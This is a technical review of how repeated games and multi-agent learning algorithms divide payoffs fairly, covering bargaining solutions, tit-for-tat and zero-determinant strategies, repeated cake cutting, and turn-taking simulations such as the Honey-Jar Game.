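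Whether limit-utility fairness is a reasonable standard therefore depends on where the units come from. Equal averages are reasonable if the units have a shared meaning outside the game, such as money or time. If each designer set the numbers separately, the Nash product or Kalai–Smorodinsky is easier to defend. Rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and then requiring equality, as in the earlier coordination game, comes close to Kalai–Smorodinsky, but the choice of range still matters. Kıbrıs mentions a variant that counts a player's best payoff even if it leaves the other below the disagreement payoff. In the game from Tossou and colleagues, both players then have a range of 0.3 to 1.8, and the variant selects 0.926 each instead of 0.908 and 0.944.

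### Computing a fair outcome from known payoffs

The egalitarian solution is easy to compute for two players with a payoff table. Tossou and colleagues prove that it never needs more than two action pairs, so a program can check every combination of two and keep the best. If one pair puts player 1 ahead and the other puts player 2 ahead, the players should use each pair in proportion to the size of the other pair's lead. In their game, player 1's gain is 1.8 higher than player 2's under (D, C), and player 2's gain is 1.7 higher than player 1's under (C, D), so the weight on (C, D) is 1.8/(1.8 + 1.7) = 18/35.

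Munoz de Cote and Littman solve the problem for stochastic games, in which each round consists of many moves and the situation changes from one move to the next. Listing every strategy would be hopeless even for a small grid on which two players walk towards their goals. Their algorithm, FolkEgal, avoids this as follows:

1. For each player, approximate the maximin value and the strategy with which the other player can enforce it.
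2. Find the joint plan that is best for player 1 and the one that is best for player 2. If both plans favour the same player in terms of gains, the one that is best for the other player is the solution.
3. Otherwise, choose a weight at which the two plans have the same weighted sum of gains, and find the joint plan that maximises this sum. This is an ordinary planning problem, as if a single agent controlled both players.
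4. If the new plan is better by this measure, let it replace whichever of the two old plans favours the same player, and repeat step 3. If not, alternate between the two current plans so that the gains are equal.
5. Add the strategies from step 1 as threats against deviation.

In the game from Tossou and colleagues, the search starts with (C, D) and (D, C). A weight of 18/35 on player 1's gain gives both outcomes a value of about 0.626. Mutual cooperation has a value of only 0.5, so the search stops at once. In general, each search step at least halves the area in which a better point could lie. If this area starts at 1, 21 steps bring the search error below 0.001. In grid games with two players, Munoz de Cote and Littman found that their algorithm led to higher total payoffs than competing methods. The algorithm assumes that partners cannot leave each other, so players who can restart would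 also need a hazing period.

With more players, leximin takes several steps. *Algorithms for Leximin-Optimal Fair Policies in Repeated Games* (Balan, Richards and Luke, 2008) considers a single decision-maker, such as a head of department assigning professors to classes, who chooses how often to use each action. A linear program, a standard method for maximising under linear constraints, finds the highest average payoff that every player can reach. The algorithm then fixes the average of a player who cannot get more, choosing the one whose fixed average restricts the remaining options least, and continues with the others. Balan and colleagues dropped plans to present this method at a conference when they learned that others had already discovered it.

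A finite repeating schedule may not be able to produce the best shares exactly. In Balan, Richards and Luke (2008), *Long-term Fairness with Bounded Worst-case Losses*, two professors take turns teaching an easy class that is worth 1 to the first and √2 to the second, while the hard class is worth nothing to either. For both to average about 0.586, the first professor must teach the easy class in a fraction √2/(1 + √2) of the semesters. This fraction is irrational, so a repeating schedule can only approximate it.

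The same work considers what to do if nobody knows when the game will end. Suppose three assignments give the professors payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1). Over an even number of semesters, alternating between the first two is best and gives each professor an average of 5, but if there is only one semester, leximin selects (1, 1). Always protecting whoever is currently worse off leads to (1, 1) every time, which gives each professor 4 points less per semester than alternating. Drawing the assignment at random gives the right averages in expectation but does not make up for a run of bad luck.

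Balan and colleagues therefore measure how far each player's total has fallen below the long-run average multiplied by the number of rounds, and try to keep the worst shortfall small. Under strict alternation, only the professor who goes second falls short, by up to 5 points, whereas under ABBA both sometimes fall short by 5. Leximin applied to the worst shortfalls thus ranks strict alternation above ABBA, although ABBA seems fairer and only ABBA meets the literal definition of limit-utility fairness. Balan and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest using accumulated shortfalls to decide between schedules.

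Finding the schedule with the smallest worst shortfall is NP-hard, but the proof uses a number of players that grows with the problem, so it does not show that the task is hard for two. A simple rule that works well is to choose, in each round, the action that would be least ahead of its target share after one more use. In the game from Tossou and colleagues, this rule plays (C, D) followed by (D, C) seventeen times, adds one more (C, D), and starts again. Whenever the game stops, each player's total is at most 0.874 below what an average of 0.926 per round would have given. That shortfall is less than half the value of a good turn.

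## What can be proved about agents that react and learn

So far, both players have known the payoffs and agreed on a plan. An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner may have neither advantage. In some games it can still force equal average payoffs on its own, just by reacting to what the partner does.

### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players' payoffs differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, and then by 5 points. Let xₜ be 1 if the opponent defects in round t and 0 if it cooperates, with x₀ = 0. Tit-for-tat defects in round t exactly when xₜ₋₁ = 1, so the opponent's lead changes by 5(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) in that round. After T rounds, the lead is

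5(x₁ − x₀) + 5(x₂ − x₁) + … + 5(x_T − x_(T−1)) = 5x_T.

The tit-for-tat player's opponent is 5 points ahead if it has just defected, and otherwise the two are level. Whatever the opponent does, their average payoffs after T rounds therefore differ by at most 5/T, which is 0.005 after a thousand rounds. *Tit-for-Tat Strategy as a Deformed Zero-Determinant Strategy in Repeated Games* (2020) shows that the strategy equalises the distributions of the two players' payoffs as well as their averages. This is because the 5s go alternately to the opponent and the tit-for-tat player, so the numbers of 5s they have received never differ by more than one.

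Equal average payoffs can be high or low. A tit-for-tat player and a constant defector both average 1. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each if both start by cooperating, but if one of them starts by defecting, they exploit each other in turn and average 2.5. In the Battle of the Sexes, with the actions labelled "own favourite" and "the other's favourite", two copying players alternate between their favourites if they meet on the first evening. If they don't meet that evening, they never do, and they earn nothing.

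The guarantee also requires the opponent to stay. A serial defector gains a 5-point lead over each tit-for-tat player it meets and leaves before the next round. The tit-for-tat player must also copy accurately. If it cooperates by mistake in one round in a hundred against a constant defector, it falls behind by an average of 0.05 points a round.

The sum above telescopes because the gap between two actions is the difference between two numbers, one for each action. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) proves that tit-for-tat equalises the averages in every symmetric game with this property. These games are the symmetric potential games, in which a single function gives what either player gains by changing its action, and they include every symmetric game with two actions. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) had already shown that they are also the symmetric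 games in which an opponent's total lead over tit-for-tat never exceeds the largest gap possible in one round.

The game with C₁, C₂ and D isn't one of them. C₂ beats C₁ by 8 points and D beats C₂ by 11, but D beats C₁ by 17, which is less than the sum of 19. An opponent that repeats C₂, D, C₁ against tit-for-tat gets 8, 11 and 0, while tit-for-tat gets 0, 0 and 17. The averages are about 6.33 and 5.67, and the opponent's lead grows by 2 points every three rounds. The opponent would earn more, 8 a round, by always playing C₁, so the cycle is only attractive to a player that wants to be ahead. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat tit-for-tat every round because it knows tit-for-tat's next move.

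When payoffs are asymmetric, tit-for-tat can fail to equalise the players' average payoffs even in games with two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma from Tossou and colleagues, if player 1 uses tit-for-tat and player 2 alternates between D and C, player 1 averages 0.95 and player 2 averages 0.90. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) examines games whose payoffs change on a fixed cycle and may favour one player in a given round. If δ_R, δ_S, δ_T and δ_P are the adjustments to the four standard payoffs, tit-for-tat still equalises average payoffs exactly when δ_R + δ_P = δ_S + δ_T.

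### Zero-determinant strategies

Tit-for-tat is one of the zero-determinant strategies, a family that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, they showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from the algebra of their proof. Ueda uses a simpler argument, known as Akin's lemma.

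Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and define the change in a round as the probability that a player cooperates in the next round minus its current move. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the share of cooperative rounds is the same whether counting starts at the first round or the second. If the player chooses its probabilities so that the change is always proportional to some combination of the two payoffs, that combination must average zero too. For tit-for-tat, the change is 1 after it has defected against a cooperator, −1 after it has cooperated with a defector, and 0 otherwise. This equals its payoff minus its opponent's, divided by 5, so the payoff difference averages zero.

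Other choices force other relations. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) writes the general relation as

a − κ = χ(b − κ),

where a is the player's own payoff, b is the opponent's, and κ and χ are constants. Equality is the case χ = 1. An "equaliser", despite its name, does something different and fixes the opponent's payoff at a constant. With the formula in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) and a target of 2, the player cooperates with probability 2/3 after mutual cooperation, 0 after cooperating with a defector, 2/3 after defecting against a cooperator, and 1/3 after mutual defection. Changing these probabilities to 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 produces an extortion strategy, which makes the player's gain over mutual defection three times the opponent's. In the table, the player's own average stands first:

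| Strategy | Relation | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | a = b | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Equaliser with target 2 | b = 2 | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| Extortion | a − 1 = 3(b − 1) | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

None of these relations depends on the opponent's goals or intelligence. The technique that lets one player force equal payoffs also lets it force a very unequal split, at least on an opponent that maximises its own payoff. Two players who both try to extort end up with equal payoffs of 1, because each would have to gain three times as much as the other.

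### Repeated cake cutting

Copying doesn't help when the players have different roles and private preferences. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* studies such a case. In each round, Alice cuts an identical cake in two and Bob takes a piece. Each values the whole cake at 1, but neither knows which parts the other prefers.

If Bob always takes the piece he prefers, Alice can exploit him. She uses his choices to run a binary search for his midpoint, the cut that makes both pieces worth 1/2 to him. After twenty rounds she knows it to within a millionth of the cake. Suppose Alice values the cake evenly and Bob's midpoint is at 0.7. She then cuts just to the left of 0.7, and Bob takes the right-hand piece, which is worth about 0.5 to him. Alice keeps a piece worth almost 0.7 to her. Bob has no regret, since he took the piece he preferred every time.

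Alice can still do almost this well if Bob is occasionally unpredictable. If his total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^α, with α below 1, and Alice knows α, her total payoff falls short of this favourable split by at most the order of T^((1+α)/2) log T. Her average shortfall per round therefore goes to zero. So in this game, a learner with vanishing regret can be exploited.

Bob can protect himself by giving up some good pieces. He divides the cake into √T intervals of equal value to him. When Alice cuts inside an interval, he takes the opposite side from the one he took the last time she cut there. Two cuts in the same interval are nearly identical, so a left piece and a right piece together are worth about one whole cake to either player. Bob then averages at least 1/2 − 1/√T, and Alice at most 1/2 plus a constant divided by √T. Alternating sides every round, wherever Alice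 cuts, would fail because she could cut at the far left whenever Bob was due to take the left piece. If Bob has to choose before he sees the cut, he can toss a coin, which gives both players 1/2 in expectation.

Alice's problem is harder because she never sees what a piece is worth to Bob. Her strategy uses approachability, an idea David Blackwell published in 1956. The player tracks several averages and tries to steer them all into a target region. This works if, whenever the averages are outside the region, the player has a move that, whatever the opponent does, won't push them further away in the relevant direction.

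Suppose Alice knows that Bob is one of two types. One values the cake evenly, and the other cares three times as much about the right half as about the left. After each round, Alice works out how much each type would have received from Bob's choices so far. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts by which these totals exceed half a cake per round, counting a negative excess as zero. She looks for a cut that satisfies

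s₁ × (value of the left piece to type 1 − 1/2) + s₂ × (value of the left piece to type 2 − 1/2) = 0.

If s₁ = s₂, this cut is at 0.6. The left piece is worth 0.6 to the first type and 0.4 to the second, and the right piece is worth 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Whichever piece Bob takes, one excess rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1. If one type is further ahead, the cut gives that type more weight.

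Because the weighted changes cancel, s₁² + s₂² grows by at most 1/2 in each round, 1/4 for each type. After t rounds the sum is at most t/2, so neither type's average can exceed 1/2 by more than √(t/2)/t, or about 0.007 after 10,000 rounds. For a Bob with unknown preferences, *Dueling Over Dessert* replaces the two types with an infinite list that approximates every possible valuation. The list also includes Alice's own valuation, so she limits an imaginary Bob with her tastes to about half, which leaves about half for her.

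With the infinite list, the guarantee converges much more slowly. After t rounds, Bob's average is proved to be at most 1/2 + (5Δ + 11)/ln(2t/5), where Δ is the highest value per unit of length that either player places on any part of the cake. Even for Δ = 1, the smallest possible value, this bound stays above 1, the value of the whole cake, for about the first 200 trillion rounds. The bound on Alice's average approaches 1/2 faster, since she gets at least 1/2 − 4/√(t − 1).

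These strategies assume nothing about how the other player behaves, but they guarantee less than tit-for-tat does. Alice can keep Bob's average from rising much above 1/2, but this doesn't ensure that he gets that much, so the averages are equal only if Bob also protects himself. Equality at 1/2 each can also be wasteful. If Alice's midpoint is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.7, a cut at 0.6 would give both players more than 1/2 if Alice kept the left piece and Bob the right.

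Equality can also arise without anyone enforcing it. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to how often the other has made each choice so far. When Alice and Bob both do this and choose simultaneously, their average payoffs converge to 1/2, with an error of at most about 0.06 for Alice and 0.03 for Bob after 10,000 rounds. But as play goes on, Alice almost always cuts at one end of the cake, so in those rounds one player gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing.

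### Learning unknown payoffs

Alice and Bob at least know their own preferences. Tossou and colleagues consider players who start without knowing any payoffs and receive random rewards between 0 and 1, whose averages depend on the action pair. The goal is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which usually equalises gains above the maximin values. The main guarantee is for self-play, with both players seeing each other's actions and rewards. The algorithm works as follows:

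1. For every action pair, record both players' average rewards and put a margin of √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) around each, where N is the number of times the players have used the pair and δ is a small error probability. With δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.30 after 100 uses and 0.03 after 10,000. All games with payoffs inside the margins count as plausible.
2. Choose the plausible game with the highest payoffs for both players. This optimism leads the players to try action pairs that may be better than they have looked so far, and more data then correct any overestimates.
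3. Estimate the maximin values cautiously, subtract them from the payoffs, and find the best combination of at most two action pairs.
4. Use those pairs in the right proportion, always picking the one that is furthest behind its target share. The players have the same data, so they arrive at the same plan without talking or sharing a coin.
5. Continue until the number of uses of some action pair has doubled, then begin a new epoch at step 1. With four action pairs, a million rounds contain at most 83 epochs.

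If the estimate of a maximin value or of the egalitarian solution is still too uncertain, the players interrupt the plan and try the action pair that causes most of the uncertainty.

With high probability, each player's regret over T rounds, relative to the egalitarian solution, is at most on the order of T^(2/3) × (ln T)^(1/3), so the average shortfall tends to zero. But the guaranteed convergence is slow. With four action pairs, the leading term of the bound allows an average shortfall of 0.46 per round after a million rounds and 0.05 after a billion.

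Tossou and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in general. An agent learning alone can typically achieve a regret of order √T. The difference comes from games like this one, where the bonus ε is small and may or may not exist:

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses X** | 1/2, 1 | 1/2 (+ ε), 1/2 (+ ε) |
| **Player 1 chooses Y** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

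Both maximin values are 1/2. Without the bonus, player 1 can never get more than 1/2, so the egalitarian solution selects (1/2, 1), which gives player 2 the best available payoff. With the bonus, player 1 can get more than 1/2, and the solution jumps to (1/2 + ε, 1/2 + ε). An error of ε in one estimate can therefore lower player 2's payoff by almost 1/2 in every round.

The players could test whether the bonus exists, but they need about 1/ε² rounds to detect it, and player 2 loses half a point in each of those rounds if there is none. If they don't test, player 1 may lose ε in each of T rounds. The two losses are similar when ε is about T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the bonus would be about 0.01 and the loss on the order of 10,000 points, whereas √T would be only 1,000. Because of this risk, the algorithm uses the action pair that favours the better-placed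 player whenever the other player's payoff still appears to be within a small tolerance of its egalitarian payoff.

Strict equality would avoid the jump. The best equal outcome is 1/2 each without the bonus and 1/2 + ε each with it, so small errors have small effects. The egalitarian solution jumps because of the tie-breaker that keeps it Pareto-optimal.

Tossou and colleagues offer a separate strategy for any other opponent, which secures the maximin value with a shortfall of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The agent must know in advance whether it faces a copy of itself. The guarantees don't cover an opponent that pretends to be a copy and later exploits the agreed plan.

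### Learning rules in equilibrium

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) addresses that kind of deviation by treating the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. Two algorithms form an efficient learning equilibrium if each player soon earns at least about as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and neither player can soon gain more than a negligible amount by switching algorithms. Both conditions must hold for every payoff table, and "soon" means within a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially with the number of actions and the required precision.

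The construction starts by trying every action pair once, which takes k² rounds if each player has k actions. The players then calculate a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, using a common rule to choose if there are several, and play it from then on. If one player deviates, the other switches to minimising the deviator's payoff. The punisher assumes that the deviator would get nothing from any action pair whose outcome it has not yet seen. Each time this assumption turns out to be wrong, the punisher learns one more entry of the payoff table, so it can be wrong at most k² times.

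In the Battle of the Sexes, the common rule could select an unequal equilibrium. The designers could instead agree to alternate between the two pure equilibria and use the same punishment. An efficient learning equilibrium can therefore give equal payoffs, but the designers have to choose a rule that does so.

Both players also have to see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games that look identical to player 1. The only equilibrium gives payoffs of (6, 9) in the first game and (1, 500) in the second. In the first game, player 2 can act as if it were playing the second and raise its payoff from 9 to 10, while player 1's payoff drops from 6 to 1.

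Another version of the construction aims for the largest total payoff and allows side payments. The players compute their gains g₁ and g₂ above their maximin values, and the one with the larger gain pays the other (g₁ + g₂)/2. In the Battle of the Sexes, if they always meet at A, player 1 would pay 1.3, changing the payoffs from 3 and 2 to 1.7 and 3.3. The formula as printed thus reverses the inequality between the players, and if g₂ is far enough below zero, it leaves player 2 below its maximin value even after the payment. Paying half the difference between the gains would fix both problems; in this example, player 1 would pay 0.5 and both players would get 2.5.

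### Which equilibrium learners reach

Work on more sophisticated learners often does not settle how payoffs are divided. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, models language-model agents that infer each other's strategies. Each agent assigns probabilities to a finite list of strategies the other might be using, draws one according to those probabilities, and plays a best response to it. With payoffs between 0 and 1, acting on a single draw instead of the full distribution lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent is 90% sure of one strategy and gives another 10%, the loss is at most 0.18.

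Kang proves that play eventually stays close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. The proof requires that every agent learns in this way and that each agent's list contains the other's true strategy. Observed play must also eventually rule out strategies that would change the agent's best response, and the theorem excludes some games without a stable pair of fixed actions. The theorem does not single out equal equilibria, since the prisoner's dilemma equilibrium mentioned earlier, with averages of 4.3 and 1.01, would satisfy it as well as mutual cooperation would. Agents that predict only the next move instead reach an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means equal but low payoffs of 1 each.

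Infra-Bayesian haggling is meant to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, but the argument for it is so far informal. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses may leave part of the other agent's behaviour open, and the agent plans for the worst case that a hypothesis allows. In the proposal, each agent acts on an ambitious hypothesis until observation contradicts it, and then tries another. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma begin by expecting to exploit each other, so both defect. As they discard hypotheses, they demand less, until their demands are compatible. Some hypotheses work like passwords, predicting that the other agent will cooperate after a certain sequence of moves. This gives the agents a way to start cooperating at the same time.

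If no move has irreversible consequences, a very patient agent provably does at least as well as any true hypothesis on its list predicts. The claim that two such agents usually end up near a Pareto-optimal outcome is still a conjecture. It assumes that both agents haggle, but they may start with different hypotheses. An agent with fewer ambitious hypotheses gives in sooner and may get a smaller share of the payoffs, because it cooperates in some rounds while the other defects. If the hypotheses differ too much, the agents may get stuck in mutual defection.

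*Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games* (Jindani, 2024) shows that a learning rule can also determine the split. Each player has a model of the other's strategy and usually plays a best response to it. Occasionally, the player tests the model against a long sample of play and replaces it if it doesn't fit. Even a model that fits may be replaced, with probability ε^f(v), where v is the player's average payoff in the sample and f is an increasing function. Since ε is small, players with low payoffs are more likely to replace a model that fits.

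Jindani's example is an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays (2, 2), mutual defection pays (0, 0), and unilateral defection pays (5, −1) or (−1, 3). If f(v) = v for both players, they spend almost all their time near an equilibrium that pays 2 each. If f divides each player's payoff by that player's largest possible gain, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does, play settles near that rule's solution, (2.4, 1.6). With this second f and ε = 0.01, player 1 would experiment with probability 0.10 at (2, 2) and player 2 with probability 0.03, while at (2.4, 1.6) both would experiment with probability 0.06. As ε shrinks, the more dissatisfied player causes nearly all the disruption, so the most durable outcome is one where both are equally satisfied.

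The choice of f thus determines how the players' payoffs compare. Their averages are equal only if both players are equally likely to experiment at any given payoff. The theorem also requires that both players follow the rule, have long memories and samples, and are very patient. The game must also have an efficient outcome at which the two values of f are equal. A coordination game that pays (1, 1) or (2, 1) has no such outcome when f(v) = v, and Jindani can guarantee only that each player gets at least 1 while both keep to the equilibrium.

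## Simulations of agents that learn by trial and error

Most of the algorithms in the previous section were designed to reach a particular kind of outcome. Ordinary learning algorithms only try to raise their own payoff, so researchers use simulations to find out how they divide the gains. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2012) reports an early comparison of five of them on every structurally different game with two players, two actions each and no tied preferences. When both players had the same favourite outcome, 95% to 99% of plays ended close to a Pareto-optimal outcome. When their favourites differed, this fell to between 76% and 81%, and only 61% to 63% came within 5% of the highest product of payoffs. The algorithms differed by less than two percentage points on this fairness test, even though some model the other player, one minimises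 regret and one computes equilibria.

These figures could not reflect turn-taking, because Albrecht and Ramamoorthy averaged each player's choices over the last fifth of a play and then calculated payoffs as if the players chose independently with those frequencies. Two players who alternate perfectly in the Battle of the Sexes each choose A half the time, so their payoffs would be calculated as 1.25 each instead of 2.5. More recent studies examine the order of play.

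### The Honey-Jar Game

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of 2 to 10 agents that compete for a single prize in the Honey-Jar Game, named after a story about bear cubs that share a jar of honey and cannot communicate. Every agent starts two steps from the jar. On each turn, all agents decide at the same time whether to move or stay, and the race ends when any of them reaches the jar.

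An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several agents, but not all, arrive together, each gets 100/n in one version of the game and 100/n² in another, where n is the number of agents. If all arrive together, the jar jams and nobody gets anything. Then everyone returns to the start for the next race. Each race is one round of the repeated game.

The largest possible sum is 100 per round, and the agents reach it whenever any one of them arrives alone. As in the Battle of the Sexes, maximum welfare therefore does not determine who gets what. Papadopoulos and colleagues use perfect alternation as their reference point, in which each agent wins alone exactly once in every n consecutive rounds. Each agent then averages 100/n per round, so perfect alternation gives both equal long-run averages and maximum welfare.

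A common measure of equality is reward fairness, the lowest total payoff divided by the highest. Papadopoulos and colleagues leave out agents that have earned nothing, because a single such agent would otherwise make the ratio 0. But if one of two agents wins every round, this leaves only the winner in the calculation and reward fairness is 1, so a high value does not guarantee that the average payoffs are equal.

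### A score for taking turns

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose six measures of alternation. The main one, CALT, looks at every stretch of n consecutive rounds. Let f be the number of different agents that reach the jar during the stretch, τ the total number of arrivals, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on the number of arrivals in each round. The stretch then scores

(f/τ)² × [(n − Y₁) + (n − Y₂) + … + (n − Yₙ)] / (n(n − 1)).

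The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents collide. The final score is the average over all overlapping stretches and equals 1 under perfect alternation.

In an example from the paper, three agents play six rounds. The winners are A, B, C, then A and B together, then C, then A:

| Stretch | f | τ | First factor | Second factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
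| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6/6 | 1 |
| B, C, A and B | 3 | 4 | 0.5625 | 5/6 | 0.469 |
| C, A and B, C | 3 | 4 | 0.5625 | 5/6 | 0.469 |
| A and B, C, A | 3 | 4 | 0.5625 | 5/6 | 0.469 |

The average is 0.602. The third stretch scores as well as the second and fourth, although C wins alone twice and A and B never do. A stricter measure in the paper counts only agents with exactly one solo win, so this stretch scores 0.

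With two agents, a stretch has two rounds and only four scores are possible. It scores 1 if the agents win one round each, 0.25 if the same agent wins both, 0.22 if they collide once and 0 if they collide twice. This makes it easy to calculate the score of some longer patterns:

| Pattern | Average payoffs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation, ABAB | 50, 50 | 1 |
| ABBA, repeated | 50, 50 | 0.625 |
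| A fair coin picks the winner of each round | 50, 50 | 0.625 |
| Both agents move or stay at random | 40.7, 40.7 | 0.48 |
| Turns of fifty rounds each | 50, 50 | 0.265 |
| A wins every round | 100, 0 | 0.25 |
| The agents collide in every round | 0, 0 | 0 |

Equal averages are poor evidence of cooperation, because six of the seven patterns have them, including the one in which the agents always collide and earn nothing. A low score is also not evidence of unequal averages or of waste. Agents that take turns fifty rounds at a time share the largest possible sum equally, yet they score almost as badly as a pair in which one agent wins everything.

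The score is also higher for ABAB than for ABBA, whereas only ABBA satisfies the literal definition of limit-utility fairness. The score does not distinguish ABBA from a series of coin tosses. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that ABBA gives both agents the same number of wins in every block of two rounds, but they choose strict alternation as the reference because each agent then waits equally long between wins.

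### Learners that do worse than chance

A score of 0.3 or 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran agents that move or stay with equal probability at every step. Two such agents produce a solo winner in 81.5% of rounds, and ten in only 19.3%. The random agents' score over 10,000 rounds was 0.486 with two agents and 0.111 with ten. Conventional measures made them look well coordinated. With two agents, for example, the one with fewer solo wins had 97% as many as the other.

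The learning agents use Q-learning, each with its own table and no communication. They start by choosing at random 90% of the time and lower this to 0.4% during training, which lasts 1,000 rounds for two agents and 385,281 for ten. Some agents see only everyone's position in the current race. Others also remember who won the previous round. The table shows the scores of the agents with memory in the version of the game with the larger payment for ties:

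| Agents | Learners | Random agents | Difference | Equivalent number of agents taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 | −34% | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 | −60% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 | −74% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 | −68% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 | −57% | 2.19 |

The last column shows the score in terms of a simpler group, in which x of the n agents take perfect turns and the others never reach the jar. Such a group scores (x/n)². Ten learners score about as well as a group in which two agents take turns and eight get nothing, though the learners did not necessarily behave that way.

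The results looked much better when measured by reward fairness, which often exceeded 0.9. It was 0.962 for five agents with memory, the group whose score was furthest below chance.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the low scores to access becoming more concentrated than it would be by chance. Collisions must also have contributed, at least with three agents. Another of the paper's measures multiplies the number of rounds with a solo winner by the number of different agents that reached the jar, then divides by n². Three agents with memory scored 0.203 on this measure. At least one agent reached the jar in any stretch with a solo winner, so at most 61% of all rounds had a solo winner, compared with 68% under random play.

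The same three agents won alone almost equally often (the ratio of the fewest wins to the most was 0.992). But they earned unequal amounts, with a reward fairness of 0.640, because one agent took part in fewer of the ties that paid something. When ties paid less, reward fairness rose to 0.909, while the turn-taking score hardly changed (from 0.142 to 0.146). So learners of this kind sometimes come fairly close to equal averages, but how close depends on details such as what a tie pays, and they waste much of the prize.

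Memory helped only in the larger groups, making almost no difference to the main score with up to five agents. With ten, agents without memory scored as well as 1.28 agents taking turns, while agents with memory scored as well as 2.19. The contrast is sharper on the measure based on solo winners. Without memory, the shortfall against chance grew from 20% with two agents to 92% with ten. When agents had memory, it was largest with five agents, at 76%, and shrank to 10% with ten.

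There is a simple reason why agents without memory do badly. Every race starts from the same positions, so if all agents follow fixed policies without randomising, every race unfolds in the same way and has the same winner or the same collision. Such agents cannot take turns. (Papadopoulos and colleagues state that both kinds of agent could represent a rotation, but this cannot be right for fixed policies that depend only on positions.)

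Agents that remember the last winner can rotate in groups of any size by following a rule such as "B after A, C after B, A after C". Their low scores therefore reflect a failure to learn. An agent that holds back gets nothing in that round and is rewarded only when its turn comes, while the other agents are also changing their behaviour. In every group size, the score rose early in training and then fell below chance as the agents stopped exploring.

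Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. With three agents it scored 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the table and 0.359 for random play. But they tested it only on agents without memory, which cannot take turns under a fixed policy, however good the network is. Whether a deep network would learn to rotate if its input included the last winner is still unknown. All the Q-learning results come from a single set of learning parameters, and Papadopoulos and colleagues present them as one documented failure, without claiming that Q-learning fails in general.

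### A learning rule that switches between efficiency and fairness

Earlier simulations had shown that a pair of learners can do much better if just one of them considers both players' payoffs. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, gave each player a strategy made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. From time to time, a learner considered a random change to its strategy, of at most 0.1 in any probability, and decided whether to keep it.

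A selfish learner keeps the change if its own payoff goes up. The alternative rule, fairness-mediated team learning, has two goals. If g is the current difference between the players' payoffs, then with probability

exp(−g² / (2σ²))

the learner keeps the change only if the sum of payoffs rises. Otherwise, it keeps the change only if the difference shrinks. The number σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, a learner whose payoff equals its partner's always goes for the larger sum. At a difference of 0.1 it does so 61% of the time, and at 0.3 only about 1% of the time.

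McAvoy and colleagues let pairs of learners adapt to each other until neither had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. The players were very patient, with a discount factor of 0.999:

| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish and one fairness-mediated learner |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2 | Mostly mutual defection; about 6% end in mutual cooperation | Mostly mutual cooperation |
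| Prisoner's dilemma where cooperation pays 3 each and alternation 4 each | Usually no cooperation | Mostly alternation |
| Harmony game where cooperation pays 1 each and alternation 1.25 each | Over 99% end at 1 each | Over 99% end at 1.25 each |
| Hero game, a variant of the Battle of the Sexes | Often the same player's favourite outcome in every round | Alternation |

Pairs that include a fairness-mediated learner can escape even from mutual defection. Both players then earn the same, so the fairness-mediated learner tries to increase their combined payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But once it cooperates more readily after its partner has cooperated, a selfish partner also gains by cooperating. Two selfish learners that started from mutual defection never escaped it.

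The rule needs to aim for both equal payoffs and a high total payoff. In the donation game, a learner that aimed only for equality ended up with equal but low payoffs, and one that aimed only for a high total let its selfish partner exploit it. Combining equality with selfishness worked about as badly as selfishness alone.

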